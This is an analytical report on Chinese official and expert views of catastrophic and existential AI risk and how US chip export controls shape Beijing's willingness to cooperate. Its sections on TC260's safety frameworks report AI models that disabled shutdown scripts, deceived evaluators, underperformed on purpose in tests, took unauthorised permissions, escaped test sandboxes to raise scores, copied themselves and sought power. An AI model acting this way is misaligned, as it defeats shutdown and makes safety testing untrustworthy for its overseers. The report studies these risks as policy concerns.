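# How the Chinese government views existential risk from AI, and how US export controls affect its willingness to cooperate

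## The question, the people who decide in Beijing, and what counts as evidence

China and the United States are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence. The Chinese government regulates AI at home, promotes it as a source of growth, and talks to other governments about its dangers. Meanwhile, the United States restricts the chips that Chinese companies can buy to build it. This report is about what Chinese policymakers believe about the risk that AI could cause a catastrophe, and whether the American chip restrictions make them more or less willing to reach agreements about that risk.

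The answers matter outside the two countries because people can misuse a model to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether engineers built it in San Francisco or Shenzhen, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank. Analysts disagree sharply about how export controls affect China's willingness to cooperate. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, argues that Chinese negotiators will not deal in good faith on AI safety, and that only maximum pressure through export controls, alongside a narrow dialogue, can change their calculations. According to Kimmel, a former US diplomat, a recent op-ed in Chinese state media accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Easing the controls would give up leverage if McGuire is right, but would remove an obstacle to agreement if the op-ed reflects what officials privately think.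 Publishing such a complaint before a negotiation would also be useful to Beijing, however, whether or not officials believe it.

Training and running large AI models takes a vast amount of calculation, or compute, and specialised chips supply most of it. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China. Sources disagree about how much this constrains Chinese AI developers. According to Fudan University, the US developer Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, argues that advanced chips remain essential for training frontier models (the most capable of their time). *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, describes real shortages but also an industry that is adapting to them.

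### Three terms for risk, and one Chinese word

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm, such as mass casualties, whether or not it is existential. A pathogen that killed ten million people, for example, would be catastrophic but not existential. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. It can be minor, as when a program keeps running on one company's server against orders, but some researchers fear a loss of control large enough to be existential.

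Chinese writers do not always distinguish these risks in the same way. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who wrote that a government-backed framework had brought "existential risks" into policy. His examples were the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI whose behaviour becomes uncontrollable. Under the definitions above, both are catastrophic risks that may or may not be existential. The newest version of the framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), was published by TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. It uses the phrase "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险) and separately refers to dangers to human survival and development. This wording comes close to the idea of existential risk without defining it, and an English summary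 can easily overstate how explicit the document is.

A larger source of confusion is the word *anquan* (安全), which covers both safety, which is mostly about accidents and unintended harm, and security, which is mostly about enemies. The phrase 人工智能安全 can therefore be translated as "AI safety" or "AI security", and translators have chosen differently. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) uses "AI Security" in the title of a think tank's white paper, TC260's official English title uses "AI Safety", and Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI for the newsletter ChinAI, uses "Safety/Security".

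*Anquan* also covers the political security of the Communist Party. The China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese official language, examined standards for generative AI that regulators issued in March 2025 in the name of *anquan*. The standards list 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Much of the testing is for forbidden political content, though someone who reads a headline saying that China has adopted an AI safety standard may expect tests for runaway AI.

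Under a heading that the official English version gives as "Inherent safety risks of AI", TC260's Framework 3.0 lists both models that reportedly disabled their own shutdown scripts to keep working and the use of export controls by "individual countries" to cut off supplies of chips, software and tools. The framework therefore treats American chip policy as an *anquan* risk. A Chinese official who proposes cooperation on AI *anquan* can put lifting chip controls on the agenda without stretching the word's meaning.

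*Anquan* is not always a cover for censorship or trade grievances. The China Media Project warned against assuming that Chinese and Western ideas of safety have converged. That warning rests mainly on the 2025 standards, and it was fair for binding rules. But Sheehan's mid-2026 *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* found that over about two years, China's internet regulator and the bodies under it had moved beyond political content to psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of human control. Readers have to check the items listed under the word to tell which sense an author means.

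### Who makes AI policy

Xi Jinping leads both the Communist Party and the state. Below Xi are the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, and the Politburo Standing Committee, its inner circle. Premier Li Qiang heads the State Council, China's cabinet, which issued the country's major AI development plans in 2017 and 2025. Ministries and regulators write nearly all the rules. As Sheehan stresses, the Party holds real political power throughout the system, either through direct reporting lines or through Party committees inside state bodies.

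No single leader below Xi is in charge of AI. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, chairs the Party commission that oversees the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Ding Xuexiang supervises economic planning and science, Zhang Guoqing supervises industry, and He Lifeng runs trade negotiations with the United States. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this fragmentation as deliberate, with Xi balancing the portfolios of senior leaders instead of putting AI under one chain of command.

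The table draws on accounts by Sheehan and the Asia Society. "2024 talks" means the first intergovernmental dialogue on AI between China and the US, held in Geneva.

| Body | Role at home | Role abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces most binding AI rules; registers models before release | Joined the 2024 talks; little experience with foreign officials on technical matters |
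| TC260, under the CAC | Drafts technical standards and the AI Safety Governance Framework | Publishes the framework in English too |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy; coordinates AI policy between ministries | Joined the 2024 talks; a possible lead for later ones |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Promotes AI in industry; co-signs the CAC's rules | Joined the 2024 talks |
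| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Advises leaders on science; funds research | Joined the 2024 talks; sent a vice-minister to the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit |
| Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) | Manages China's own export controls and trade tools | Takes part in trade talks |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) | Has little authority over domestic AI policy | Leads AI diplomacy; led the 2024 delegation |

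The police, the intelligence service and the military have stakes too, and outsiders see less of them.

Broadly, the foreign and commerce ministries negotiate, and the CAC regulates with help from TC260 and the industry ministry. The negotiators cannot commit the regulators. According to the Asia Society, the foreign ministry lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the other bodies, and the NDRC can step in over the commerce ministry in sensitive cases. The CAC is close to the top leadership through Cai, but works mostly on domestic matters. No single Chinese institution both specialises in judging the risks of frontier models and has the authority to act on its findings. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which represents the country among foreign AI safety institutes, is a network of existing institutions and does no testing of its own. The Asia Society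 finds a similar gap between expertise and authority in Washington.

The people Chinese leaders send to talks also affect what is discussed. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to Geneva to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. This slightly oversimplifies the Chinese delegation. Sheehan's list of its members includes the CAC and the science and industry ministries, although the foreign ministry's department for North America was in charge.

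By September 2026, AI talks had moved to the trade negotiators. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that He Lifeng led the Chinese side in New York, opposite US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The commerce ministry afterwards called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House called the channel the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (see Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). So officials who normally handle tariffs and export restrictions now also handle AI risk, even though Bessent's New York proposal for an AI incident alert system left out chip controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

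The agencies that lead on AI policy change over time. After the 2017 plan, the science ministry took the lead and the CAC played only a marginal part, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The CAC then became the main regulator. After ChatGPT appeared, top leaders apparently told the NDRC, without announcing it, to coordinate AI policy across the government. Sheehan has heard that one of the NDRC's vice-chairs runs a working group to do this but cannot confirm it, and describes parts of the overall account as informed speculation. Since even a specialist with good contacts in Beijing cannot establish who runs the group, confident claims about its discussions deserve suspicion.

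### What counts as evidence

Statements are the most plentiful evidence and the weakest. Speeches, summaries of leaders' meetings, company pledges and frameworks are easy to produce, and a government can warn about runaway AI while doing nothing to slow it. They are still worth reading closely, because Chinese official language is formulaic and a change in the formula is usually intentional. *AI Safety in China #20*, by Concordia AI, which works on AI safety there, compared the summary of a 2025 Politburo study session with earlier texts. A Party plenum in 2024 had asked only for oversight systems, while the 2025 summary called for technical monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response. Almost the same list appears in TC260's Framework 3.0 the following year. A phrase that moves from the Politburo into a technical document has become an instruction for somebody, which makes it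 stronger evidence than a line in a speech, though it doesn't show that anyone has acted on it.

Apart from translation, the most common difficulty with official statements is judging who they are meant for, because officials who address foreigners may be trying to make China look good. Sheehan and Singer concluded that Framework 2.0, the 2025 version, was aimed mainly at a domestic audience, and so was a better guide to official thinking than a diplomatic paper would be. Although its official English translation and reference to China's global governance initiative suggest a foreign audience, the CAC had it released during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, and the earlier version had already led to Chinese technical standards.

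An act that requires a sacrifice is stronger evidence than one that doesn't. A binding rule slows companies down, a budget for safety research takes money from something else, and a delayed release gives rivals time. But a sacrifice doesn't show which concern motivated it. The draft of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* was mainly meant to stop AI systems from producing content the Party finds objectionable, according to the introduction to the translation by Georgetown University's CSET. Compliance is expensive, but that is almost no evidence of whether officials fear a catastrophe. When the final version appeared, CSET also thought it was unclear how far the stricter measures could be enforced in such a competitive industry.

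Motives can also be mixed. Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, sees tighter regulation, a willingness to slow model releases and a hard line against Nvidia chip imports as parts of one long-term strategy to own the AI systems that developing countries will run on and to set the rules. A safety advocate looking only at the slower releases could read them as caution, and both readings fit. When a private company stages a release, officials may also have had nothing to do with it.

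The best evidence of how export controls affect China's willingness to cooperate would be a change in its behaviour when the controls tighten or loosen. If officials broke off safety talks after a new chip rule and returned after a concession, that would be stronger evidence than their speeches. But such episodes are few, and tariffs, summits and new models arrive in the same months, so the effect of the controls is hard to isolate. Officials also seldom publish their reasons, and they may exaggerate their reluctance to cooperate in order to win concessions.

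An American account of the Biden years, in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, shows that even participants find it hard to tell why Chinese officials changed their position. The officials at first rebuffed attempts to discuss the subject, partly because export controls angered them, but later agreed to talk. The speaker says they came to realise that the world expected the two powers to lead and that talking had little downside, and does not cite easier access to chips as a reason. But the speaker does not claim to know whether the Americans "wore them down or won them over".

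Treating "China" as a single actor makes all of this evidence easier to misread. Foreign headlines can use "China" to mean a CAC official worried about dissent, a trade negotiator who wants chips or a scientist alarmed by loss of control. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that not all policy comes from Xi's pronouncements, and that intellectuals help to inspire and frame it. How much they help is contested. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* judges that many of the academic debates have had limited influence on policymaking. A Chinese professor's warning is therefore evidence about the government only if one can trace how it reached someone with the power to act on it.

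## What Chinese leaders and official documents say about catastrophic risk

Chinese officials have warned publicly about losing control of AI since at least July 2023, when Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, briefed the Security Council. Zhang wanted to stop the technology from becoming "a runaway wild horse", and said people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". He also called for early warning systems, for testing AI throughout its life cycle, and for a guarantee that machines would not kill autonomously.

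These words appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. The memo gathers statements by Chinese officials and scientists to show that China wants to coordinate on AI, and it includes only favourable ones. Readers can use it to find out what officials have said, but not to judge how often they say it or what else they say.

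In October 2023 the foreign ministry published the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had proposed. In the passages that MIRI quotes, the ministry supports UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI and encourages using AI to prevent AI risks. Neither idea goes as far as a mechanism for halting AI. The initiative matters mostly because TC260 wrote its safety frameworks to implement it.

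The Communist Party's own documents used drier language. In July 2024, the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee, called for systems to oversee AI safety but gave little detail. That November, Xi and US President Joe Biden publicly agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement was narrower than Zhang's appeal but much more specific.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned of a "gray rhino", a stock phrase for a large and obvious danger that people ignore, if "reckless competition among countries" continued. He wanted robust rules, agreed under the UN, so that AI would turn out to be Ali Baba's treasure cave and not Pandora's box. Ding blamed rivalry between states, and in the passage MIRI quotes he did not say what the danger was. The speech is therefore weak evidence that he fears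 runaway AI, since he could have given it mainly because he wanted Washington to lift its chip controls.

The Politburo study session of April 2025 went further than the plenum. It called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, as Concordia AI noted. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang asked for a global governance framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible". In January 2026, at a Politburo session on future technologies in general, Xi himself raised the danger of losing control, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, who contributed to DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's later speech.

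During these years, Chinese officials used their vivid language about AI risk with foreign audiences. Zhang and Ding were speaking at international gatherings, where a metaphor doesn't commit anyone to anything. The Party texts contain no animal metaphors, but they are better evidence of what officials believe.

### Xi's speech of July 2026

Xi gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, his first in-person appearance there. A full text is valuable because, as Arcesati points out, outsiders had mostly known his views on AI from summaries of Politburo sessions. The official English version, Xi's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance* (2026), is about 1,350 words long. The table gives approximate word counts for its main subjects, leaving out about 490 words of greetings, history of technology and general appeals.

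| Subject | Words | Where Xi raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth, innovation and open source | 215 | First of four main points; account of China's AI industry |
| Risk, safety and human control | 160 | Second point; a paragraph on China's own efforts; one sentence near the end |
| Objection to stretching "national security" | 25 | Last sentence of the second point |
| Diversity of civilisations | 85 | Third point |
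| Global governance and help for developing countries | 380 | Fourth point; much of the second half |

Risk takes up about an eighth of Xi's speech, less than growth and far less than governance and aid, but it comes second among the four main points, ahead of civilisations and governance. In that section, Xi asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". The Politburo's list in 2025 was much the same.

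In the next sentence Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. This is the closest he came to discussing technology barriers. He did not mention chips or export controls, although he probably had them in mind. The complaint fits in a passage on safety because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

MIRI's memo quotes the sentence about human control but leaves out the complaint that immediately follows it. The memo also leads with Xi's most striking line, that "we must" keep improving measures to "forestall loss of control", which comes near the end of the speech, after an offer of 5,000 training places for developing countries. The quotations are accurate, but someone who had read only the memo would think the speech was about danger, when it was mainly about growth and partnership. Zhang had compared AI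 to a wild horse, but in 2026 Xi promised that the "fine steed of AI" would gallop with both speed and stability.

It is harder to establish what Xi meant by "loss of control" (失控, *shikong*). Chinese leaders have long wanted AI to be "controllable", which, as Arcesati notes, can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. "Loss of control" is newer, and this was Xi's first known use of it about AI specifically. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a study by the Tsinghua University research centre CISS, found no established definition of the term as applied to AI in the Chinese literature. The study used the everyday sense, which covers both a machine that stops following its rules and people who can no longer manage it. That sense could apply to anything from a warehouse robot that ignores its instructions to a superintelligence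 that people cannot control.

Regulators often seem to mean the smaller kind of loss of control. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

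Arcesati doubts that the speech was about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, which preoccupies AI safety researchers abroad. An essay in the Party's top theory journal the day before Xi spoke was more about a wider worry, that people would give up their judgement and power to machines. The questions near the start of the speech partly reflect this worry too. Xi's first question in *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance System* (2026), in a translation published by the newsletter Sinocism, is how humans are to "get along with" machines that have begun to think. This suggests he expects people to live with such machines, and it is not a proposal to stop building them.

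Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, sees a modest but real shift. Safety used to come at the bottom of leaders' remarks or get a dutiful mention alongside other topics. In July 2026 Xi gave it more space twice in a few days, first at a national science and technology conference and then in Shanghai. Lu thinks Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while those models lagged. Now that the models are approaching the frontier, she argues, China needs to engage with other countries' fears if it wants to be a credible leader. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic, and her explanation doesn't require officials in Beijing to be more frightened than before.

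### The three safety frameworks

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework gives much more detail than any speech. The committee has published a version every September since 2024, under the guidance of the CAC. Xinhua, the state news agency, announced the latest version in *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), which lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre among the drafters, along with research institutes and companies. The framework therefore shows what experts were willing to write under a regulator's supervision.

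The first version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), lists 26 risks. The last, under ethics, is that AI could become uncontrollable in the future. In the official English version, AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and eventually be "attempting to seize control from humans". The Chinese text is more tentative. A closer translation, in China Media Project's *responding to ai risks* (2024), reads "it is not ruled out" that AI could do these things.

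Help with making weapons comes somewhat earlier, listed 21st. TC260 wrote that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It advised developers to keep sensitive material from these fields out of training data. None of the 26 risks is about models that deceive their testers, resist shutdown or improve themselves. Export restrictions are listed 13th, as a threat to the supply of chips, software and tools. The order is not necessarily a ranking, since the list starts with faults inside AI systems and moves on to effects on society. But TC260 put loss of human control next to changing attitudes to employment and fertility, and evidently saw it as a remote possibility.

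Framework 2.0, from September 2025, added that this scenario might begin with a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in AI's intelligence, after which AI might gather resources, copy itself and seek power, The Straits Times reports. TC260 also added a principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control", and an appendix on trustworthy AI. According to Sheehan and Singer, the appendix calls for a human control system at critical stages, so that people keep the final say. TC260's technical guidance also suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, two years after Zhang spoke of a stop button.

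The second version changed less on weapons than Sheehan and Singer imply. They include misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in the "significant evolution in risks covered", and cite the exclusion of sensitive training data as a countermeasure, but both ideas were already in the 2024 text. TC260 added a fuller account of how the danger arises. Sheehan and Singer read this as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern model inevitably takes in knowledge with military uses. Extremists might then get that knowledge through retrieval, which lets a model look things up in outside documents.

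Framework 3.0, from September 2026, describes part of the scenario as already happening. In the preface, TC260 wrote that AI shows a self-accelerating trend of "recursive self-improvement" (自我递归提升), in which AI systems improve themselves and each improvement speeds up the next. The committee called for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this trend will exceed what people can foresee and control.

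The 2026 version's first group of risks, faults in the models themselves, now includes behaviour that departs from expectations. To complete a task, a model may take permissions and resources without authorisation, and may even deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions (主动欺骗评测人员、隐藏真实能力、拒绝用户指令). Besides the disabled shutdown scripts, TC260 cited industry reports of models that noticed they were in a test, then deliberately performed worse or covered up what they had done. It also cited reports of models that broke out of an isolated test environment and entered real outside systems to raise their scores. TC260 concluded that such behaviour makes AI systems harder to interrupt and safety tests harder to trust.

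The same group includes a failure of alignment in training, which leaves a model that has not properly learned safety rules. Arcesati's doubt about Xi may be justified, but the framework drafted two months later describes the problem that foreign AI safety researchers work on.

However, the most extreme outcome, escape from human control, is still in the final category, "secondary" risks. That category takes up about two of the eleven pages on risk in the Chinese text, and also covers effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics.

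The new version focuses mostly on AI agents. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained why on state television, in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Wen said that since late 2025, large models have gone from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so what they do online now has effects in the physical world. One risk in Framework 3.0 is that an agent pursuing a legitimate goal decides to launch a cyberattack and does so unprompted. In severe cases, TC260 wrote, this could cause large-scale incidents without warning.

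In 2024, TC260 promised to act promptly on risks to national security, the public interest and the rights of individuals. In 2026, it extended that promise to cover risks to human survival and development (人类生存发展). The framework now also aims to "actively research" agreed guidelines for dealing with catastrophic risks, though it does not yet set any.

Framework 3.0 clearly draws on Xi's speech. Its opening sentence repeats one of his almost word for word, and it presents itself as a search for answers to the four questions he asked in Shanghai. The frameworks seem to have influenced Xi's language too. The 2025 version introduced secondary risks as a category, and in 2026 Xi spoke of "inherent and secondary risks". Xi may not have read any of the frameworks, but someone who helps write his speeches probably knows their vocabulary.

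No version of the framework is law. The first was neither a mandatory regulation nor a national standard, according to DataGuidance's *China*, an overview from a legal information service, and Sheehan and Singer describe the second as non-binding. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), an English version of the television interview, Wen calls the third a benchmark that regulators may follow when supervising companies. A company that ignores the framework therefore breaks no rule, though regulators might ask it to explain why. TC260 also moves quickly to turn its frameworks into standards. Ten days after releasing the second version, it invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks.

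### How much weight officials give to extreme risk

These texts could mean that extreme risk has become part of how Chinese officials think about AI. But officials may also be including it in a long list of concerns still dominated by social stability and the Party's own security, or mentioning it to make a good impression abroad.

The main evidence for the first reading is how the texts have changed. In two years, TC260 went from listing the risk last, as a remote possibility, to naming specific behaviours near the front and citing cases. A purely ceremonial document would seem to have little reason to explain how models deliberately underperform in tests. TC260 also released the 2026 version at the opening of the national cybersecurity week in Jinan, a domestic event like the one it had used the year before.

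But the list of risks is long, and extreme risk does not come first. Readers can infer little about priorities from the three versions, since a committee can add a risk without removing another. Where the drafters did state a priority, it was development. Framework 3.0 calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), and the 2024 version has a similar line. Sheehan and Singer, who take the frameworks seriously, concluded in 2025 that China gave development more weight than risk in both rhetoric and practice. They also found that the main reason for binding rules had been to control politically sensitive content, and they expected this to continue.

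The way state media presented Framework 3.0 at home also favours the second reading. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a summary on the state radio's website, concentrates on data, compliance and the division of responsibility between government and companies. A CAC official quoted there criticised current practice for inadequate testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails, and for poor coordination on matters such as personal data. The summary gives no indication that the framework discusses human survival. This is weak evidence of what the drafters believe, because an official summary for the general public might leave out alarming material on purpose, but it is better evidence of what the government wants people to take away.

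Concern for the Party's security overlaps with concern about losing human control of AI. Sheehan and Singer mention the fear that AI could escape human control "and therefore the party's". A government that wants to supervise every organisation has its own reasons to dislike a machine that nobody can supervise. Concern for the regime could lead to some of the same precautions as concern for humanity, such as monitoring, testing and the ability to shut a system down. The two concerns would lead to different views of a powerful AI that obeyed the Party perfectly. Few officials in Beijing would be troubled by such a system, though many people abroad would be.

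Some officials also see American AI as a source of danger. On 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released Framework 3.0, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote in a government outlet about Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to The Straits Times, Chen argued that such advanced US models could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security. This fear of very large-scale harm is probably sincere, but it also gives China a reason to build stronger models of its own. TC260 expressed a milder version of the same suspicion in Framework 3.0. It complained that the makers of closed models design the safety mechanisms alone and leave outsiders little way to check them, but it also acknowledged that users can remove the safety mechanisms from open models.

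The frameworks do serve China's diplomacy. In its statement on the 2025 version, the CAC promised to advance cooperation under multilateral mechanisms and to share the benefits of AI with all of humanity (translation by Geopolitechs). The 2026 version gives a role to the new World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded. Chinese diplomats use similar language elsewhere. In September 2026, Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative to the UN, urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. This doesn't show that the concern is insincere, because a government can use a real concern for diplomatic purposes.

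That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that would need Chinese cooperation. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, because it regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability". Su is not an official, and the objection he described was partly to who would set the terms. Beijing might still accept a slowdown it had helped to design, but no Chinese leader proposed one in the statements above.

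CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) concludes that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. This belief would explain most of the record. If good monitoring and an emergency switch can keep AI under control, an official can plan for loss of control and still promote faster development without contradiction. Extreme risk is now part of the official vocabulary, and the people who draft policy understand it in some technical detail, but nothing leaders have said shows that they rank it above growth or political control.

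None of the leaders quoted here mentions human extinction, either in Xi's speech or in the quoted remarks of Li, Ding and Zhang. MIRI had good reason to include such a statement in its memo, but the person who speaks of extinction there is a scientist, Yi Zeng, who told a Security Council briefing in July 2023 that the risk exists in both the short and the long term. Officials come closest with the phrase about human survival and development in Framework 3.0. The phrase appeared earlier in a commentary by the cybersecurity professor Hong Yanqing, who wrote that the 2025 version's new principle must guard against runaway risks of this kind, according to China Daily. But Hong is an academic and TC260 is a standards committee, and both rank far below the people who would have to approve an agreement with Washington.

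## The scientists and advisers behind the official view

In China, policy ideas often reach the government mainly through academics, some of whom advise senior Party leaders directly. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes a small, well-connected group of academics who have long warned about catastrophic AI risk. Many work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They wrote about losing control of AI well before Xi mentioned it, and may have influenced that part of his speech, but their influence is much harder to show than their connections.

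### How advice reaches the leadership

Scientists can reach China's leaders most directly by briefing them. Zheng Nanning, an AI researcher, briefed the Politburo at its study session in April 2025. That July, at the World AI Conference, Zheng warned that recursive self-improvement could lead to a loss of control, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* on the conference. What Zheng told the Politburo isn't public, and Zheng may well have been more cautious with the country's leaders than at the conference.

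Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises the State Council, chaired an expert committee under the science ministry. In 2021 the committee published ethical norms, including a call to keep AI under human control at all times. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also sits on the committee.

University institutes advise officials and also maintain foreign contacts. Tsinghua has Xue's Institute for AI International Governance, the security think tank CISS, and the computer science institute of Andrew Yao, whom Xi has praised in a public letter. University presidents are generally Party officials, as Singer and colleagues point out, and research priorities stay in line with national goals, so none of these people is an outside critic.

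This makes the experts' public statements hard to interpret. Logogram suggests that a prominent scientist may be repeating a message on instruction, or may want to join a global class of farsighted visionaries. But experts have considerable freedom where the leadership has not settled on a view. Most of the remarks Logogram collected were in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and many came from speeches to entirely Chinese audiences, so it seems very unlikely that they were meant to fool foreigners.

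### What the best-known advisers say

Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, has given some of the starkest warnings. At the 2024 World AI Conference he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than people, and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". In 2025 he warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", according to MIRI. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Xue's institute, describes a July 2026 workshop where Yao gave a more technical list of frontier risks: misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion". He also called for shared standards and tests that others can reproduce.

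Zeng is more doubtful that a solution exists. On a panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he said that nobody had "a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough" to rule out catastrophe. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and a statement the same year that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He has also said that a future superintelligence may see humans as humans see ants, and that if humans cannot be kind to other forms of life, it has little reason to be kind to humans.

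Xue sounds more like an official. In a July 2026 interview with the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, he divided AI risk into misuse, loss of control and effects on society, and called loss of control "the most concerning" (translated in the newsletter Pekingnology, 2026). He said his own view was that "humanity must retain ultimate control". He also said nobody could know how capable AI might become if it began to improve itself without engineers, and called this "a stage that must be avoided". When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, Xue described this danger but did not say yes or no. Much of the rest of the interview praises Xi's foresight and China's sense of responsibility. The interview is good evidence that the Party will let its own readers hear about runaway self-improvement, but weaker evidence of what Xue says in private.

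Zhang Ya-Qin, who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, compared AI to nuclear technology in 2023. He said that if humankind had the choice, it might be "best not to discover dangerous materials like uranium and radium". *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes the remark.

Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, focuses on relations with Washington. In April 2025 Xiao argued that the two countries should rebuild trust to "address the existential risks of AI". Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who is also at Tsinghua, made a similar case but put more blame on the United States. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, Fu (2025) recalled telling Henry Kissinger in 2019 that if countries turned advanced AI on one another, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". She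 then wrote that years of American efforts to block China's technological progress had been "poisoning the atmosphere for cooperation". Fu seems both worried about the machines and angry about the technology restrictions. That counts against treating every Chinese complaint about the restrictions as a bargaining tactic, although Fu, as a career diplomat, would know that the complaint is also useful in bargaining.

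### Experts who see the danger differently

Zhang Bo, who is also at Tsinghua and helped found the AI field in China, worries mostly about AI systems already in use. In 2022 he said scientists had expected to lose control of robots only once the machines were about as clever as people, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was talking about neural networks that nobody can reliably steer, and his examples of harm were biased algorithms and deepfake fraud. At the time he dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to create weapons. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems, so he has a commercial reason to stress present faults.

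Other experts have thought that very powerful AI is a long way off. A research centre run by Zeng surveyed Chinese students and scholars in AI-related fields and published the results in 2023. About 76 percent thought that "strong AI", a term that includes human-level AI and superintelligence, was possible, but most did not expect it before 2050. Someone with that timetable could agree with everything Yao says and still leave the problem to the next generation of officials. However, the respondents had not seen the AI agents that worried TC260 in 2026.

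Huang Tiejun, who chairs the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), has held several of these positions. He expects human-level AI around 2045, and he signed the pause letter. He later said that the answer to a sharp spear is to strengthen the shield, not to blunt the spear. BAAI has produced little safety research, according to Logogram, but Zhou Bowen's Shanghai AI Laboratory has produced a good deal. Zhou argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, which he calls the "AI-45° Law" after the line they would form on a graph.

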